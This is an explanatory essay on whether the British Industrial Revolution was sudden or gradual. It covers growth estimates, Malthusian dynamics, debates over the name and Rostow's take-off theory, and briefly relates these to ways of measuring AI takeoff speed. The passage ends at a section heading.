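# Was the Industrial Revolution sudden or gradual? The timing evidence and its use in arguments about AI takeoff

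## What industrialization changed and how its speed is measured

The Industrial Revolution was the change from an economy of farms and workshops, which ran on muscle, wind and water, to one of factories, coal and steam. It began in Britain, and textbooks commonly date it from about 1760 to 1840. Economic historians agree that it was important but disagree about how fast it happened. Some think growth rose sharply within a few decades. Others think it accelerated over two or three centuries, and that the textbook period was only a faster part of that longer rise. The dispute now also interests people who try to forecast how fast artificial intelligence will change the economy.

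British workers left farming early. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) puts farming's share of the labour force in England at 58 per cent in 1522 and 39 per cent by 1700, and in Britain as a whole at less than 24 per cent by 1841. Accounts of industrialization usually include the same few inventions. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine for pumping water out of mines in 1712. In 1764–65 James Hargreaves devised the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin eight or more threads at once. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine suited to large mills, and James Watt patented a steam engine that burned far less coal. Watt and Matthew Boulton went into business building such engines in 1776. Public steam railways came much later, with the Stockton and Darlington line opening in 1825 and the Liverpool and Manchester in 1830.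 *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) dates the start of English productivity growth to about 1600, before any of these machines.

### Output, output per person and productivity

Total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. If a village produces only grain, and its harvest rises from 100 tonnes one year to 102 the next, its output has grown by 2 per cent. Output per person is total output divided by the population. If the village also grew from 100 people to 101, its output per person rose by only about 1 per cent. For small changes, growth in output per person is roughly output growth minus population growth.

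Nobody in 1700 compiled national accounts, so historians have had to reconstruct them. Broadberry and his co-workers estimated farm output from manorial accounts, inventories of dead farmers' estates and later farm records. They filled a gap between 1492 and 1553 with a formula based on prices and wages. For industry they used sources such as export records for woollen cloth and counts of working blast furnaces. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population, so the figures cannot show any gain per person in those services, even if there was one. The series covers England up to 1700 and Great Britain from 1700 to 1870.

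Productivity, which economists call total factor productivity, is output relative to the combined quantity of labour, capital and land used to produce it. It differs from labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. If a village has 10 per cent more workers, fields and tools, and harvests 15 per cent more grain, its productivity has risen by about 5 per cent.

Growth accounting applies the same idea to a whole country, where the inputs grow at different rates. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, uses the standard version:

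growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

The weight α is the share of profits in national income. Between 1780 and 1800, British output grew by 1.48 per cent a year, capital by 1.50 and hours worked by 1.02. With α at 0.40, capital accounts for 0.60 points of the growth and labour for 0.61. That leaves 0.27 for productivity, less than a fifth of the total. For 1856–73, the same calculation with α at 0.35 attributes 1.34 of the 2.38 points of growth to productivity, more than half. By this measure, the British economy improved its methods much faster in the railway age than when the first cotton mills were operating.

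Productivity growth here is a residual, the output growth left after subtracting the contribution of inputs, so it absorbs every error in the other figures. Estimates from around 1980 had output growing by 2.7 per cent a year in 1801–30 and productivity by 1.3 per cent. Later research cut output growth to 1.62 per cent but barely changed the input estimates, so productivity growth fell to 0.19 per cent and most of the apparent burst of technical progress disappeared. The figures for hours worked are also uncertain. Crafts acknowledges this and notes that a rival set of estimates would make labour productivity fall between 1760 and 1800. His formula also omits land, which other growth accounts weight separately.

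### From growth rates to doubling times

Annual growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction g each year, after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For small g, ln(1 + g) is close to g, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent.

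Output growing at 0.1 per cent a year doubles in about 700 years. Over a 70-year lifetime it rises by 7 per cent, which a bad harvest could hide. At 1 per cent, output doubles once in that lifetime. At 3 per cent, it doubles about every 23 years and ends the lifetime nearly eight times as large. Broadberry's growth rates for Britain convert as follows.

| Period | Total output, % a year | Doubling time | Output per person, % a year | Doubling time |
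|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750s | 0.49 | 143 years | 0.19 | 368 years |
| 1750s–1800s | 1.21 | 58 years | 0.44 | 159 years |
| 1800s–1850s | 2.08 | 34 years | 0.74 | 95 years |

The doubling time of total output fell to about a quarter of its earlier length in roughly a century. Yet even in the first half of the nineteenth century, average income was growing so slowly that it would have taken most of a century to double. Much of the argument about speed depends on whether a writer means total output or average income.

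### Why progress once produced people instead of income

The difference between the two columns is population growth, which before industrialization could offset nearly all of the gains. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. Gregory Clark's draft chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* models it with three assumptions: birth rates rise as living standards rise, death rates fall as living standards rise, and living standards fall as population grows. The third holds because the supply of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

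Clark calls the income at which births equal deaths the subsistence income, though it need not mean hunger. England's population was stable in both 1400 and 1650, yet a farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650.

If farmers adopt a better plough, harvests and income per person rise. Better-fed families have more surviving children, so births exceed deaths and the population grows. More people then share the same land, and income per person falls. Population growth stops only when income returns to the subsistence level, because that level depends on births and deaths, not on farming technology. The lasting effect is a larger population at the old standard of living.

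Income per person can be written as A × (Z/L)^α, where A is productivity, Z is land, L is the number of people and α here measures the importance of land in production. A 20 per cent rise in A raises income by 20 per cent at first, but the population then grows until income is back where it started. This happens once L^α has also risen by 20 per cent. If α is one half, the population is then 44 per cent larger, and so is total output. Because income per person ends up unchanged, population is the better indicator of technical progress in such an economy. It is also the main basis for estimates of world output before about 1800.

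Cross-country evidence fits the Malthusian mechanism. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found that before industrialization better technology and more productive land went with denser populations but not with significantly higher incomes. How strongly the mechanism held in England is less settled. Clark argues that population growth immediately absorbed the technical advances of the later eighteenth century. Broadberry estimates that English output per person rose by 0.18 per cent a year between the 1270s and 1700, enough to double it, and concludes that the country was escaping Malthusian limits long before the factories. The speed of the population response may explain part of the difference, since a slow response could let incomes stay high for generations before population caught up. In their working paper, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate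 that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that half of the population loss from a plague would still remain after more than a century. They cite earlier estimates of 107 and 431 years for the same half-life.

The mechanism also explains why output per person grew slightly faster in the half-century after the Black Death, at 0.76 per cent a year, than in the first half of the nineteenth century. After the plague, England's population shrank by about 1 per cent a year, which left more land for each survivor. In the nineteenth century, population grew by 1.34 per cent a year and income per person still rose. Growth theorists use the term "post-Malthusian regime" for a stage in which the two rise together.

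### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Calling the Industrial Revolution "abrupt" can mean at least four different things. The first is that the growth rate jumped within a generation, say 25 or 30 years. The second is that a statistical test finds a trend break, a date at which the underlying growth rate changed. The third is about causes, and is that a new kind of growth process began, such as an escape from the Malthusian mechanism. The fourth is that the change was short relative to the earlier doubling time.

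A change can be gradual by one measure and sudden by another, as a made-up series shows. Suppose output grows at 0.1 per cent a year for a thousand years, then the growth rate rises in a straight line to 2 per cent over the next 150 years and stays there. In any 25 years of the rise, the rate increases by only about a third of a percentage point, so there is no jump within a generation. Yet the whole rise takes less than a quarter of the 700 years that output previously needed to double. A historian could call this change gradual and a forecaster could call it sudden while agreeing on all the facts.

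Now suppose the growth rate in the series is proportional to the size of the economy: 0.1 per cent a year when output is 1, 0.2 per cent when it is 2, 0.4 per cent when it is 4, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth. The growth rate takes 500 years to double for the first time, but much later it jumps from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent in about 31 years, roughly a generation, even though no new process has begun.

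Tests for trend breaks can also mislead. Suppose underlying growth doubles overnight, from 1 to 2 per cent a year, but annual figures scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 50 years of data on each side of the jump, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.6 points. The usual threshold for significance is about two standard errors, or 1.2 points, so a test will miss the 1-point jump more often than it detects it. Detection is even less likely if the year of the jump is not known in advance.

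Published conclusions about the speed of the Industrial Revolution can be compatible if they refer to different timescales. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) finds gradual acceleration and no "take-off", which means he rejects a jump within a few decades. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel weighs hyperbolic growth against a step-change spread over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Crafts could be right that there was no jump within a few decades, and this slower step-change could still have happened.

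### Why arguments about AI cite industrialization

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the economy or the balance of power. Writers measure its speed by how long the transition takes, but they define its start and end differently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and called the transition fast if it took minutes to days and slow if it took decades or centuries. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used world output, and defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020)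 applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output and found that industrialization was also slow by this standard. The choice of measure matters because AI's capabilities and its economic effects may not grow at the same pace. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, people who expect a rapid takeoff often think that AI could advance quickly inside laboratories before it has much effect on the wider economy.

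Arguments about AI takeoff use the Industrial Revolution partly as a comparison for size. The economists Trammell and Korinek write that AI has raised the possibility of a transformation "as profound as the Industrial Revolution". Industrialization is also one of very few known cases in which the growth rate of the whole economy shifted. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) points out that if new machines caused this shift, then technology alone can sometimes change growth on a global scale, and another shift may follow. Some writers also apply the mechanism behind industrial growth to AI. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that British growth took off when coal and steam reduced the economy's dependence on land, and asks whether AI could do the same for dependence on labour. It concedes that labour's share of income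 has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

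## Whether "Industrial Revolution" is the right name

The writers who introduced the name "Industrial Revolution" had no estimates of national output and did not use it to mean a jump in the growth rate. Some historians who think industrialization was gradual have still wanted to drop the name, because "revolution" suggests a sudden break.

### How the term reached English

French writers began to use the phrase *révolution industrielle* in the 1820s and 1830s, with their own political revolutions in mind. They applied it to places such as Rouen, a textile town where new machines were changing the work. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, regards most of these early uses as little more than literary similes. The economist Adolphe Blanqui applied the phrase to England in 1837, and two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to it.

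Friedrich Engels made much more of the term. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), he argued that the industrial revolution mattered as much to England as the political revolution had to France. He described a country that was still feudal in the eighteenth century, where rural workers lived in idyllic ignorance until machines turned them into a proletariat. Coleman credits Engels with the idea of industrialization as a single traumatic event. Engels took some of this picture of sudden change from the writers Peter Gaskell and Thomas Carlyle, though neither used the term.

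Hardly anyone in England used the phrase "industrial revolution" at the time. John Stuart Mill did in 1848, when he wrote that opening a country to foreign trade sometimes worked "a complete industrial revolution", but he weakened this in later editions to "a sort of industrial revolution". Coleman suggests two reasons why the phrase was rare, while admitting that it is risky to draw conclusions from its absence. "Revolution" reminded English readers of the violence in France, and "industry" still usually meant hard work.

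Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England*, published in 1884, made the term familiar in English. Toynbee, an Oxford economist and social reformer, gave the lectures in 1881–82 and died in 1883.

Toynbee saw the essence of the revolution as "the substitution of competition for the medieval regulations" that had governed how people produced and shared wealth. Magistrates, for example, had once fixed wages. He argued that in the early days of competition, employers used their strength to push wages down to starvation point. Factory owners no longer knew their hundreds of workers personally, and a cash payment became the only tie between them. He concluded that free competition could produce wealth without producing well-being.

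Toynbee gave figures for some of this. He reckoned that England's population had never grown by more than 3 per cent in a decade before 1751, and that it grew by 18 per cent between 1811 and 1821. Landowners enclosed nearly 7 million acres of common and waste land between 1760 and 1843, compared with a few hundred thousand in the previous half-century. Spending on poor relief rose from 3 shillings 7 pence per head in 1760 to 13 shillings 3 pence in 1818. But his chapter on the revolution's main features contains no estimate of national output or average income, so a finding that output grew slowly does not refute him. His account would be weaker if the old regulations had mostly lapsed well before 1760, or if poverty had grown for reasons unrelated to competition. He blamed part of the growth in poverty on high grain prices and the badly designed Poor Law.

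### Gradualists before the growth estimates

By the early twentieth century, views about the speed of industrialization had become tied to views about trade policy. Howe finds in *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* that historians who wanted tariffs tended to describe a long, slow rise under state protection, while free traders tended to describe a sudden change after 1760, once the old controls had decayed. William Ashley, a leading academic supporter of tariffs, held that the Industrial Revolution only carried older changes further and faster, whereas Henry Gibbins, a free trader, stressed how sudden it was.

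Historians' politics matched their views of the period only loosely, though. William Cunningham supported tariffs but still thought the age of invention was rapid and violent, even if he saw it as only one phase of a longer movement. Paul Mantoux published the most detailed history of the period in 1906, at the height of the tariff controversy. He identified the revolution with the rise of the factory, and Howe finds little sign that the tariff question interested him.

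John Clapham and Herbert Heaton, the two leading economic historians of the 1930s and 1940s, avoided the term "Industrial Revolution". Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, counts them among the scholars who could not accept that economic change is ever revolutionary. Clapham is a doubtful example, because Howe places Clapham's 1926 history of the early railway age firmly among the accounts of discontinuity. Clapham may have objected more to the term than to the idea that the economy changed abruptly.

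T. S. Ashton brought the name back into general academic use in 1948 with a short book, *The Industrial Revolution, 1760–1830*. He also distrusted the name, but thought it so well established that proposing a substitute would be pedantic. He was more definite about the timing, writing that Britain had no revolution in techniques, industrial structure or social life between 1700 and 1760, which put the break after 1760.

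David Landes restated the case for the name in *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), the most influential history to treat new technology as the primary change. He later also argued that growth in income per person sped up enough to mark a break. The two claims need different evidence, because machines could have transformed cotton spinning while average income barely moved.

### Did each generation describe its own economy?

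Cannadine (1984), in *The present and the past in the English industrial revolution 1880–1980*, argued that the accounts kept changing because historians saw the past through the economic worries of their own time. He divided the century into four phases.

From the 1880s to the 1920s, social surveys revealed the extent of poverty in Britain, and historians focused on the human misery that industrialization had caused. From the mid-1920s to the early 1950s, readers were preoccupied with war and slumps, and historians emphasized cycles of boom and depression. The West then grew rapidly for two decades, and a new field, development economics, studied how poor countries might catch up. Historians now presented Britain as the first case of economic growth, and Walt Rostow proposed his short, sharp "take-off". In a 1982 review for the London Review of Books, Cannadine had already described scholars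 of those years searching Britain's past for guidance on developing poor countries. After 1974 growth faltered, and historians began to describe the Industrial Revolution as slow and limited. The low growth estimates of Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley belong to this last phase.

This is good evidence about why historians chose their questions, but much weaker evidence about the answers. Poverty, trade cycles and growth are different subjects, so true accounts of each are compatible. Where two generations did disagree about the same thing, the date of an estimate does not show whether it is right. For example, the downward revisions of the 1980s depended partly on how much weight cotton should have in an index of industrial output, which anyone can check without knowing how the British economy was doing in 1982.

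The pattern has exceptions. Ashley and Gibbins lived in the same economy but disagreed about how fast the Industrial Revolution was. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) argued for radical change during a phase that should have favoured gradualism. Still, Cannadine gives a reason to be careful with any consensus, including the present gradualist one. If historians share a preoccupation, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their judgements independently.

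### Cameron's case against the term

The American economic historian Rondo Cameron argued for abandoning the name "Industrial Revolution" in two articles, from 1981 and 1982, that both had "misnomer" in the title. He argued for it again in a 1990 exchange with Max Hartwell. His case has four premises, some stronger than others.

Cameron began from the claim that the term has no scientific standing. In *La révolution industrielle manquée* (1990), he called it a catchphrase that Toynbee, a naive young reformer, had popularized to draw attention to the moral degradation of the working classes. Part of this argument rests on the term's origins, which are older than he implied, since Engels and Briavoinne had used it decades earlier. A demand for scientific standing would also rule out most names for historical periods. Mokyr points out that Cameron freely used "Middle Ages", a label that comes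 from a book of 1688 and that nobody in the Middle Ages used.

His next premise was that the process was long. Katigbak, in *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants*, lists among his reasons the slow and continuous improvement of machinery across the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Defenders of the name mostly agree with him about the length. Mokyr accepts that seventy years is long by the standard of the American and French revolutions. But length counts against the name only if a revolution has to be short, which depends on what the word means.

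Cameron also objected that farming, trade and population changed along with industry, and that other countries industrialized too. Toynbee would have agreed about farming, because he thought the agrarian revolution played as large a part as the one in manufacturing. If Cameron is right, "industrial" is too narrow, but the change could still have been a revolution. Later industrialization elsewhere doesn't show that Britain had no break of its own. Evidence that several countries changed in the same way at the same time would count more heavily against a separate British break.

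The last and most practical premise is that the word misleads. People who hear "revolution" may picture something like the French Revolution and expect the economy to have changed within a few years. This is plausible, and a survey of students could test it. It is a good reason to explain the term whenever it appears, but it does not show that another term would be better.

Even if all four premises hold, they show that the name is a poor one, not that nothing remarkable happened. Michael Fores went further in *The myth of a British Industrial Revolution* (1981), arguing that there had been no such event.

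Coleman also called the Industrial Revolution a myth, but in the anthropologists' sense of a story that expresses what a society believes. Trade unionists told it as a story of suffering and struggle. In the 1970s and 1980s, museums and Conservative politicians retold it as a triumph of enterprise. Coleman thought both versions were half-truths about a real transformation. He was just as critical of historians who reduced the Industrial Revolution to growth rates until it almost disappeared, and who ignored what people at the time believed. *Modern conceptions of the Industrial Revolution*, O'Brien and Quinault's 1993 introduction to a book for undergraduates, lists him with Cameron and Fores among those who attacked the term. That is misleading, because he wanted historians to describe the Industrial Revolution more fully.

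### Judging a revolution by its results

Hartwell said that there had been an Industrial Revolution, "and it was British". Defenders of the name usually compare the country before and after. They argue that the change from villages and workshops to cities and factories was enormous, whether it took thirty years or a hundred and thirty. O'Brien and Quinault compare the term with "Renaissance" and "Reformation", which historians still use despite continuing arguments about dates and causes.

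Mokyr adds that the change lasted. Economies had grown before 1750 but then stagnated or declined, whereas Britain moved onto a permanently different path after 1760. In a later survey, *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture*, O'Brien applies a similar test by asking whether Britain's experience fundamentally changed the chances of sustained growth. On this view, the revolution was a change in kind because growth continued instead of petering out.

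This is a reasonable use of the word, but a revolution defined by its results need not be fast. The spread of farming took thousands of years and would count as a revolution by the same standard. The test can also be applied only in hindsight. Mokyr concedes that in 1815 nobody could have known whether the progress of manufacturing would last.

He also claims that practically any economic variable changed far faster between 1760 and 1830 than in any period since the Black Death. This is an overstatement, because a table in the same essay includes Crafts's estimates that income per person grew by 0.3 per cent a year in 1700–1760, only 0.17 per cent in 1760–1800, and 0.52 per cent after 1800. Broadberry's later figures do show faster growth in the second half of the eighteenth century, so whether change sped up depends on whose estimates one uses as well as on which variable.

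### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some historians' opinions of the name do not match their accounts of what happened. Clapham mostly avoided the term but, on Howe's reading, described a break. A. E. Musson wrote in 1978 that the British economy of 1850 was not very different from that of 1750, yet in 1982 he published a rebuttal of Fores.

Mokyr concludes that the quarrel over the name is about "the efficiency of discourse". Historians grouped a series of events under a label, and the label is useful if people know roughly what it refers to. Archival evidence can't show how fast a change must be to count as a revolution. He also argues that there is no test for continuity, because national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster. That is true of the period as a whole, but each of those series can still be tested for a break.

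Much of the confusion comes from writers using "Industrial Revolution" to mean different things. Mokyr sorts them into four schools by what they think changed most.

| What the name refers to | A leading example | Evidence about its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition replacing regulation | Toynbee | When wage-fixing and other old controls lapsed |
| Factories replacing work at home | Mantoux | How many people worked in factories, and when |
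| Faster growth of the whole economy | Rostow | Estimates of output, income and investment |
| New technology | Landes | When inventions appeared and how quickly firms adopted them |

A follower of Landes and a growth economist can therefore disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden without disputing any fact. If two growth economists disagree about how sudden it was over the same decades, better estimates could show which is right. Rostow's claim of suddenness is the easiest to check because he gave dates and numbers.

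## Rostow's theory of a twenty-year take-off

The American economic historian Walt Rostow gave the most exact version of the claim that the Industrial Revolution was sudden. He argued that Britain moved from slow, reversible growth to lasting growth in about two decades, from 1783 to 1802, and that other countries later did the same. He developed the theory in the 1950s while campaigning for American aid to poor countries. A short take-off helped his case because it implied that aid could be temporary.

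*Historical growth modelling* traces the idea of take-off to a book Rostow published in 1952, which defined it as a rise in the volume and productivity of investment that brings a sustained rise in income per person. His 1956 article placed take-off in a sequence of three stages, which he extended to five in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960).

In a traditional society, most people farm, and output per person has a ceiling because nobody regularly applies modern science to production. During the preconditions for take-off, banks appear, trade widens and a central state grows strong enough to overrule regional landowners, but most people still work by the old methods. The take-off follows and lasts a decade or two. In the drive to maturity, which takes about forty more years, firms extend modern methods from a few industries to most of the economy. The age of high mass-consumption comes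 when ordinary families can buy cars and household appliances.

Rostow set three conditions for a take-off. Investment had to rise from about 5 per cent of national income to more than 10 per cent. One or more manufacturing industries, which he called leading sectors, had to grow very fast. The country also needed political and social institutions that would spread growth from those industries to the rest of the economy. He allowed exceptions to the 5 per cent starting point, such as Canada and Argentina, which needed expensive infrastructure before they could take off.

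Rostow dated the French and American take-offs to the decades before 1860, the German one to the third quarter of the nineteenth century, the Japanese one to the last quarter, and the Russian and Canadian ones to the quarter-century before 1914. He thought India and China had begun theirs in the 1950s. In a later memoir, *Development* (Rostow, 1984), he moved the German take-off to the second quarter of the nineteenth century, a large shift for an event supposed to last about twenty years.

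### Why growth would sustain itself

Britain's leading sector was cotton. On Rostow's account, mill owners who adopted the new machines made high profits and put much of the money into more mills. Their workers needed housing, food and services, and the mills needed machinery, so other businesses expanded too. More of the national income went to people who saved a large part of it and invested it in modern industry. Rostow expected every leading sector to slow eventually, but growth would continue because the first boom had helped to create new leading sectors to replace the old ones.

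The figures of 5 and 10 per cent make sense in light of a growth model that many economists used in the 1950s. Jakiela (2026), in *The Big Push*, sets out its main assumption, which is that output is proportional to capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other equipment used in production. Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had proposed the model separately. Suppose an economy needs v pounds of capital for each pound of yearly output, and invests a share s of its output after replacing whatever has worn out. Its capital then grows by s pounds for every pound of output, which adds s/v pounds to output the next year:

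growth of output = s / v

Suppose a country has a capital-output ratio of 3.5 and its population grows by 1.4 per cent a year. If it invests 5 per cent of its output, output grows by about 1.4 per cent a year, which only keeps pace with population, so income per person doesn't grow. If it invests 10 per cent, output grows by about 2.9 per cent and income per person by about 1.5 per cent, enough to double in just under fifty years. Doubling the investment share only doubles the growth rate of total output, but it raises the growth of income per person from about zero to a modern rate.

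The formula works only if v stays the same. Extra machines add less output if there are no extra workers to run them, and better methods can raise output without new capital. Jakiela notes that the model was meant to explain business cycles, and that Domar later disavowed its use for poor countries.

### How fast British investment rose

Economists debated the theory at a conference in Konstanz in 1960. The critics included Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds. His own list of distinguishing features included fast and sustained growth in income per person, usually alongside a growing population; a shift of workers into industry and towns; and a rising share of investment. Without such a list, an observer can recognize a take-off only afterwards,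 by seeing that growth continued. Kuznets also compared Rostow's dates with the national accounts then available and did not find the doubling of investment that the theory required.

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who published a standard set of British growth estimates in 1962, also thought the increase in investment was modest. They estimated that investment was roughly 5 to 7 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century and rose to about 10 per cent in the railway age.

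In *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021) compare their estimates of domestic investment as a percentage of GDP with those of Charles Feinstein from 1978 and Crafts from 1985.

| Decade | Broadberry and de Pleijt | Crafts | Feinstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | 3.3 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1770s | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 1780s | 4.8 | 7.0 | 12 |
| 1790s | 7.0 | 7.9 | 13 |
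| 1800s | 6.3 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 1810s | 5.7 | 11.2 | 11 |
| 1820s | 4.9 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 1830s | 7.5 | – | 12 |
| 1840s | 10.5 | – | 12 |
| 1850s | 9.7 | – | 10 |
| 1860s | 10.2 | – | – |

Feinstein and Crafts used the same investment figures, but Crafts divided them by a GDP series that grew more slowly. Because that series reaches the same end point, it starts from a higher GDP, so his early investment shares are smaller. Broadberry and de Pleijt used new estimates of both capital and GDP, and measured the shares in current prices, while the other two columns use 1850s prices.

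None of the three series doubles during Rostow's take-off. From the 1780s to the 1800s, the investment share falls from 12 to 11 per cent in Feinstein's series, and rises from 7.0 to 8.5 in Crafts's and from 4.8 to 6.3 in Broadberry and de Pleijt's. The closest to a jump is Broadberry and de Pleijt's increase to 7.0 per cent in the 1790s, which had disappeared by the 1820s. The share took about fifty years to climb from 4 per cent to more than 10 in Crafts's series, and about seventy to climb from 5 per cent to 10 in Broadberry and de Pleijt's. These figures are for gross investment, which includes the replacement of worn-out capital. Rostow meant net investment, which would be a lower share.

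The estimates would miss a burst of mill-building that ran ahead of production. Feinstein had no full record of what manufacturers spent on mills and machines, so he assumed that this spending was proportional to the increase in industrial output, and Broadberry and de Pleijt did the same. But the burst would have to be very large to support Rostow's claim. Industry accounted for only about 15 per cent of British fixed investment in the first decade of the nineteenth century, so doubling industrial investment would raise total investment's share of national income by only about one percentage point.

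Investment also explains less of British growth than the formula implies. Output grew by 1.08 per cent a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, and Broadberry and de Pleijt attribute 0.38 points of this to capital, 0.45 to labour and 0.26 to productivity. Capital accounted for half of growth only between the 1830s and the 1860s, when Britain was building its railways. Rostow was right that industrial Britain invested much more than pre-industrial Britain, but the change took a century. Fixed investment was only 2 to 4 per cent of GDP in the early modern period, while total investment, including investment overseas, was nearly 14 per cent by the 1860s.

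### Take-offs in other countries

Easterly (2006), in *Reliving the 50s*, tested whether countries usually become rich through take-offs. He was challenging a revived argument that large aid-financed investment would lift poor countries out of stagnation. He counted a country as taking off if its income per person grew by between −0.5 and 0.5 per cent a year in one period and by more than 1.5 per cent a year in every later period.

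Among today's rich countries, only Japan had a take-off by this definition, after 1870. Elsewhere growth rose in steps. The median rate for rich countries was 0.2 per cent a year in 1600–1820, 0.8 per cent in 1820–70, 1.3 per cent in 1870–1913 and 1.6 per cent in 1913–60. British growth rose from 0.3 per cent in 1700–1820 to 1.3 per cent in 1820–70, and did not pass 1.5 per cent until after 1960.

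This is good evidence against a leap to modern growth rates, but a poor test of Rostow's dates for Britain, because the 1700–1820 average combines his whole take-off with eighty years of earlier growth. The result also depends on the threshold. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited* (2016) requires only that income per person grow by an average of 1 per cent a year for 25 years. It takes this benchmark from the United Kingdom in 1823–48, a period that began two decades after Rostow's take-off ended.

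Easterly found more take-offs among poorer countries, but not many. Of 44 with figures going back to at least 1913, five qualified: Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. His second definition allowed growth of up to 1 per cent before the take-off and required more than 2 per cent afterwards. This added China, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam but excluded Hong Kong, India and Singapore. Of the 71 countries, rich and poor, whose income per person had risen from below $2,000 to above it, only eight had done so through a take-off by either definition. The early data are limited. Nepal, North Korea and South Korea have identical growth rates in all three periods before 1950, which suggests that someone applied a regional guess to all of them.

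He also ran a statistical procedure on data from 139 countries that estimates the number and dates of trend breaks, so he did not have to choose the periods himself. With his original thresholds, it found one take-off, in Costa Rica in 1945. When he treated growth that was statistically indistinguishable from zero as zero, it also found take-offs in Bolivia, Brazil and Cape Verde. None of the countries from his earlier tests were among these four, partly because several lacked annual figures for the relevant years. Because the countries that fit the take-off pattern change with each method, the pattern is unlikely to be the normal route to wealth.

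High investment did not distinguish the successful countries either. In 1950–75 Singapore invested 43 per cent of GDP, the highest share in the sample, but India invested 11 per cent and Indonesia 9 per cent, which put both in the bottom third. However, Easterly had no investment data from before 1950, so he could compare only levels of investment, whereas Rostow's condition was a rise in investment.

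Sudden accelerations in growth are common, but they seldom last. Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik looked for cases after 1950 in which growth per person rose by at least two percentage points for eight years or more. Easterly reports that they found such episodes most often among the poorest quarter of countries, but that most later faded. Few of them therefore fit Rostow's theory, which requires growth to be both sudden and lasting.

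### Rostow's reply

Rostow thought his critics were wrong to test his theory against national totals. He argued in his memoir that new technology enters an economy through particular industries, each of which grows quickly and then slows. National growth can look steady while one leading sector replaces another, so historians have to study the industries separately. He also denied that the rise in investment was a separate cause of take-off, saying it was at least as much a result of earlier growth in the leading sectors. He blamed the confusion on economists who were used to the Harrod-Domar model. The economist Albert Fishlow had concluded in 1965 that Rostow had two theories of take-off, one about industries and one about national totals, but Rostow insisted that they were two aspects of a single process.

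The reply saves part of the theory, because if investment follows growth in the leading sectors, a slow rise in investment does not show that the cotton industry grew slowly. But Rostow had also written in 1960 that a decade or two of take-off transforms the basic structure of the economy and society, and a change that large should be visible in national totals.

In his reply, Rostow also gave up the number that had made the theory easy to test. To replace it, he would have had to say how fast a leading sector must grow, and how much of its growth must spread to other industries within twenty years. Robert Solow, a leading growth theorist, had asked for this kind of detail at Konstanz. Rostow answered that a country needs a minimum of infrastructure, and entrepreneurs who put the available technology to use, but he did not quantify either. He conceded that the problem might have no solution,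 because growth also depends on politics and society.

### Growth that lasted and growth that did not

In some countries that Rostow said had taken off, growth later slowed or reversed. He dated Russia's take-off to before 1914, but in Easterly's data income per person in the Soviet Union and its successor states fell by 1.1 per cent a year between 1975 and 2001. Rostow later placed several Latin American take-offs in the 1930s, and growth in that region dropped from 2.5 per cent a year in 1950–75 to 0.8 per cent afterwards. The Minneapolis Fed paper keeps the term "taking off" but avoids Rostow's word "sustained" for this reason.

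Growth persisted in Britain and the other early industrializers. From 1820 to 2001, growth per person in the median rich country averaged 1.6 per cent a year, and most rich countries were close to that figure. Some of this regularity arises because the sample includes only countries that are rich today, which excludes any whose growth stopped early. Still, the figures support Mokyr's point that industrial growth lasted, and its persistence needs an explanation even if no common timetable fits every country.

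The idea of leading sectors has lasted better than the dates or the investment rule. British cotton grew extremely fast in the decades Rostow chose, but an industry that starts small enough can double several times without raising national output much.

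## Fast-growing industries in a slowly growing economy

Between 1770 and 1815, British cotton output rose by about 2,200 per cent and iron output by about 350 per cent, while the economy as a whole grew by roughly 90 per cent. Gradualists rely mainly on the figure for the whole economy, which their critics think leaves out much of what changed. Historians have also disagreed about how small a share of the economy cotton and iron made up, and about what was happening in the rest of it.

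### Lower growth and a richer starting point

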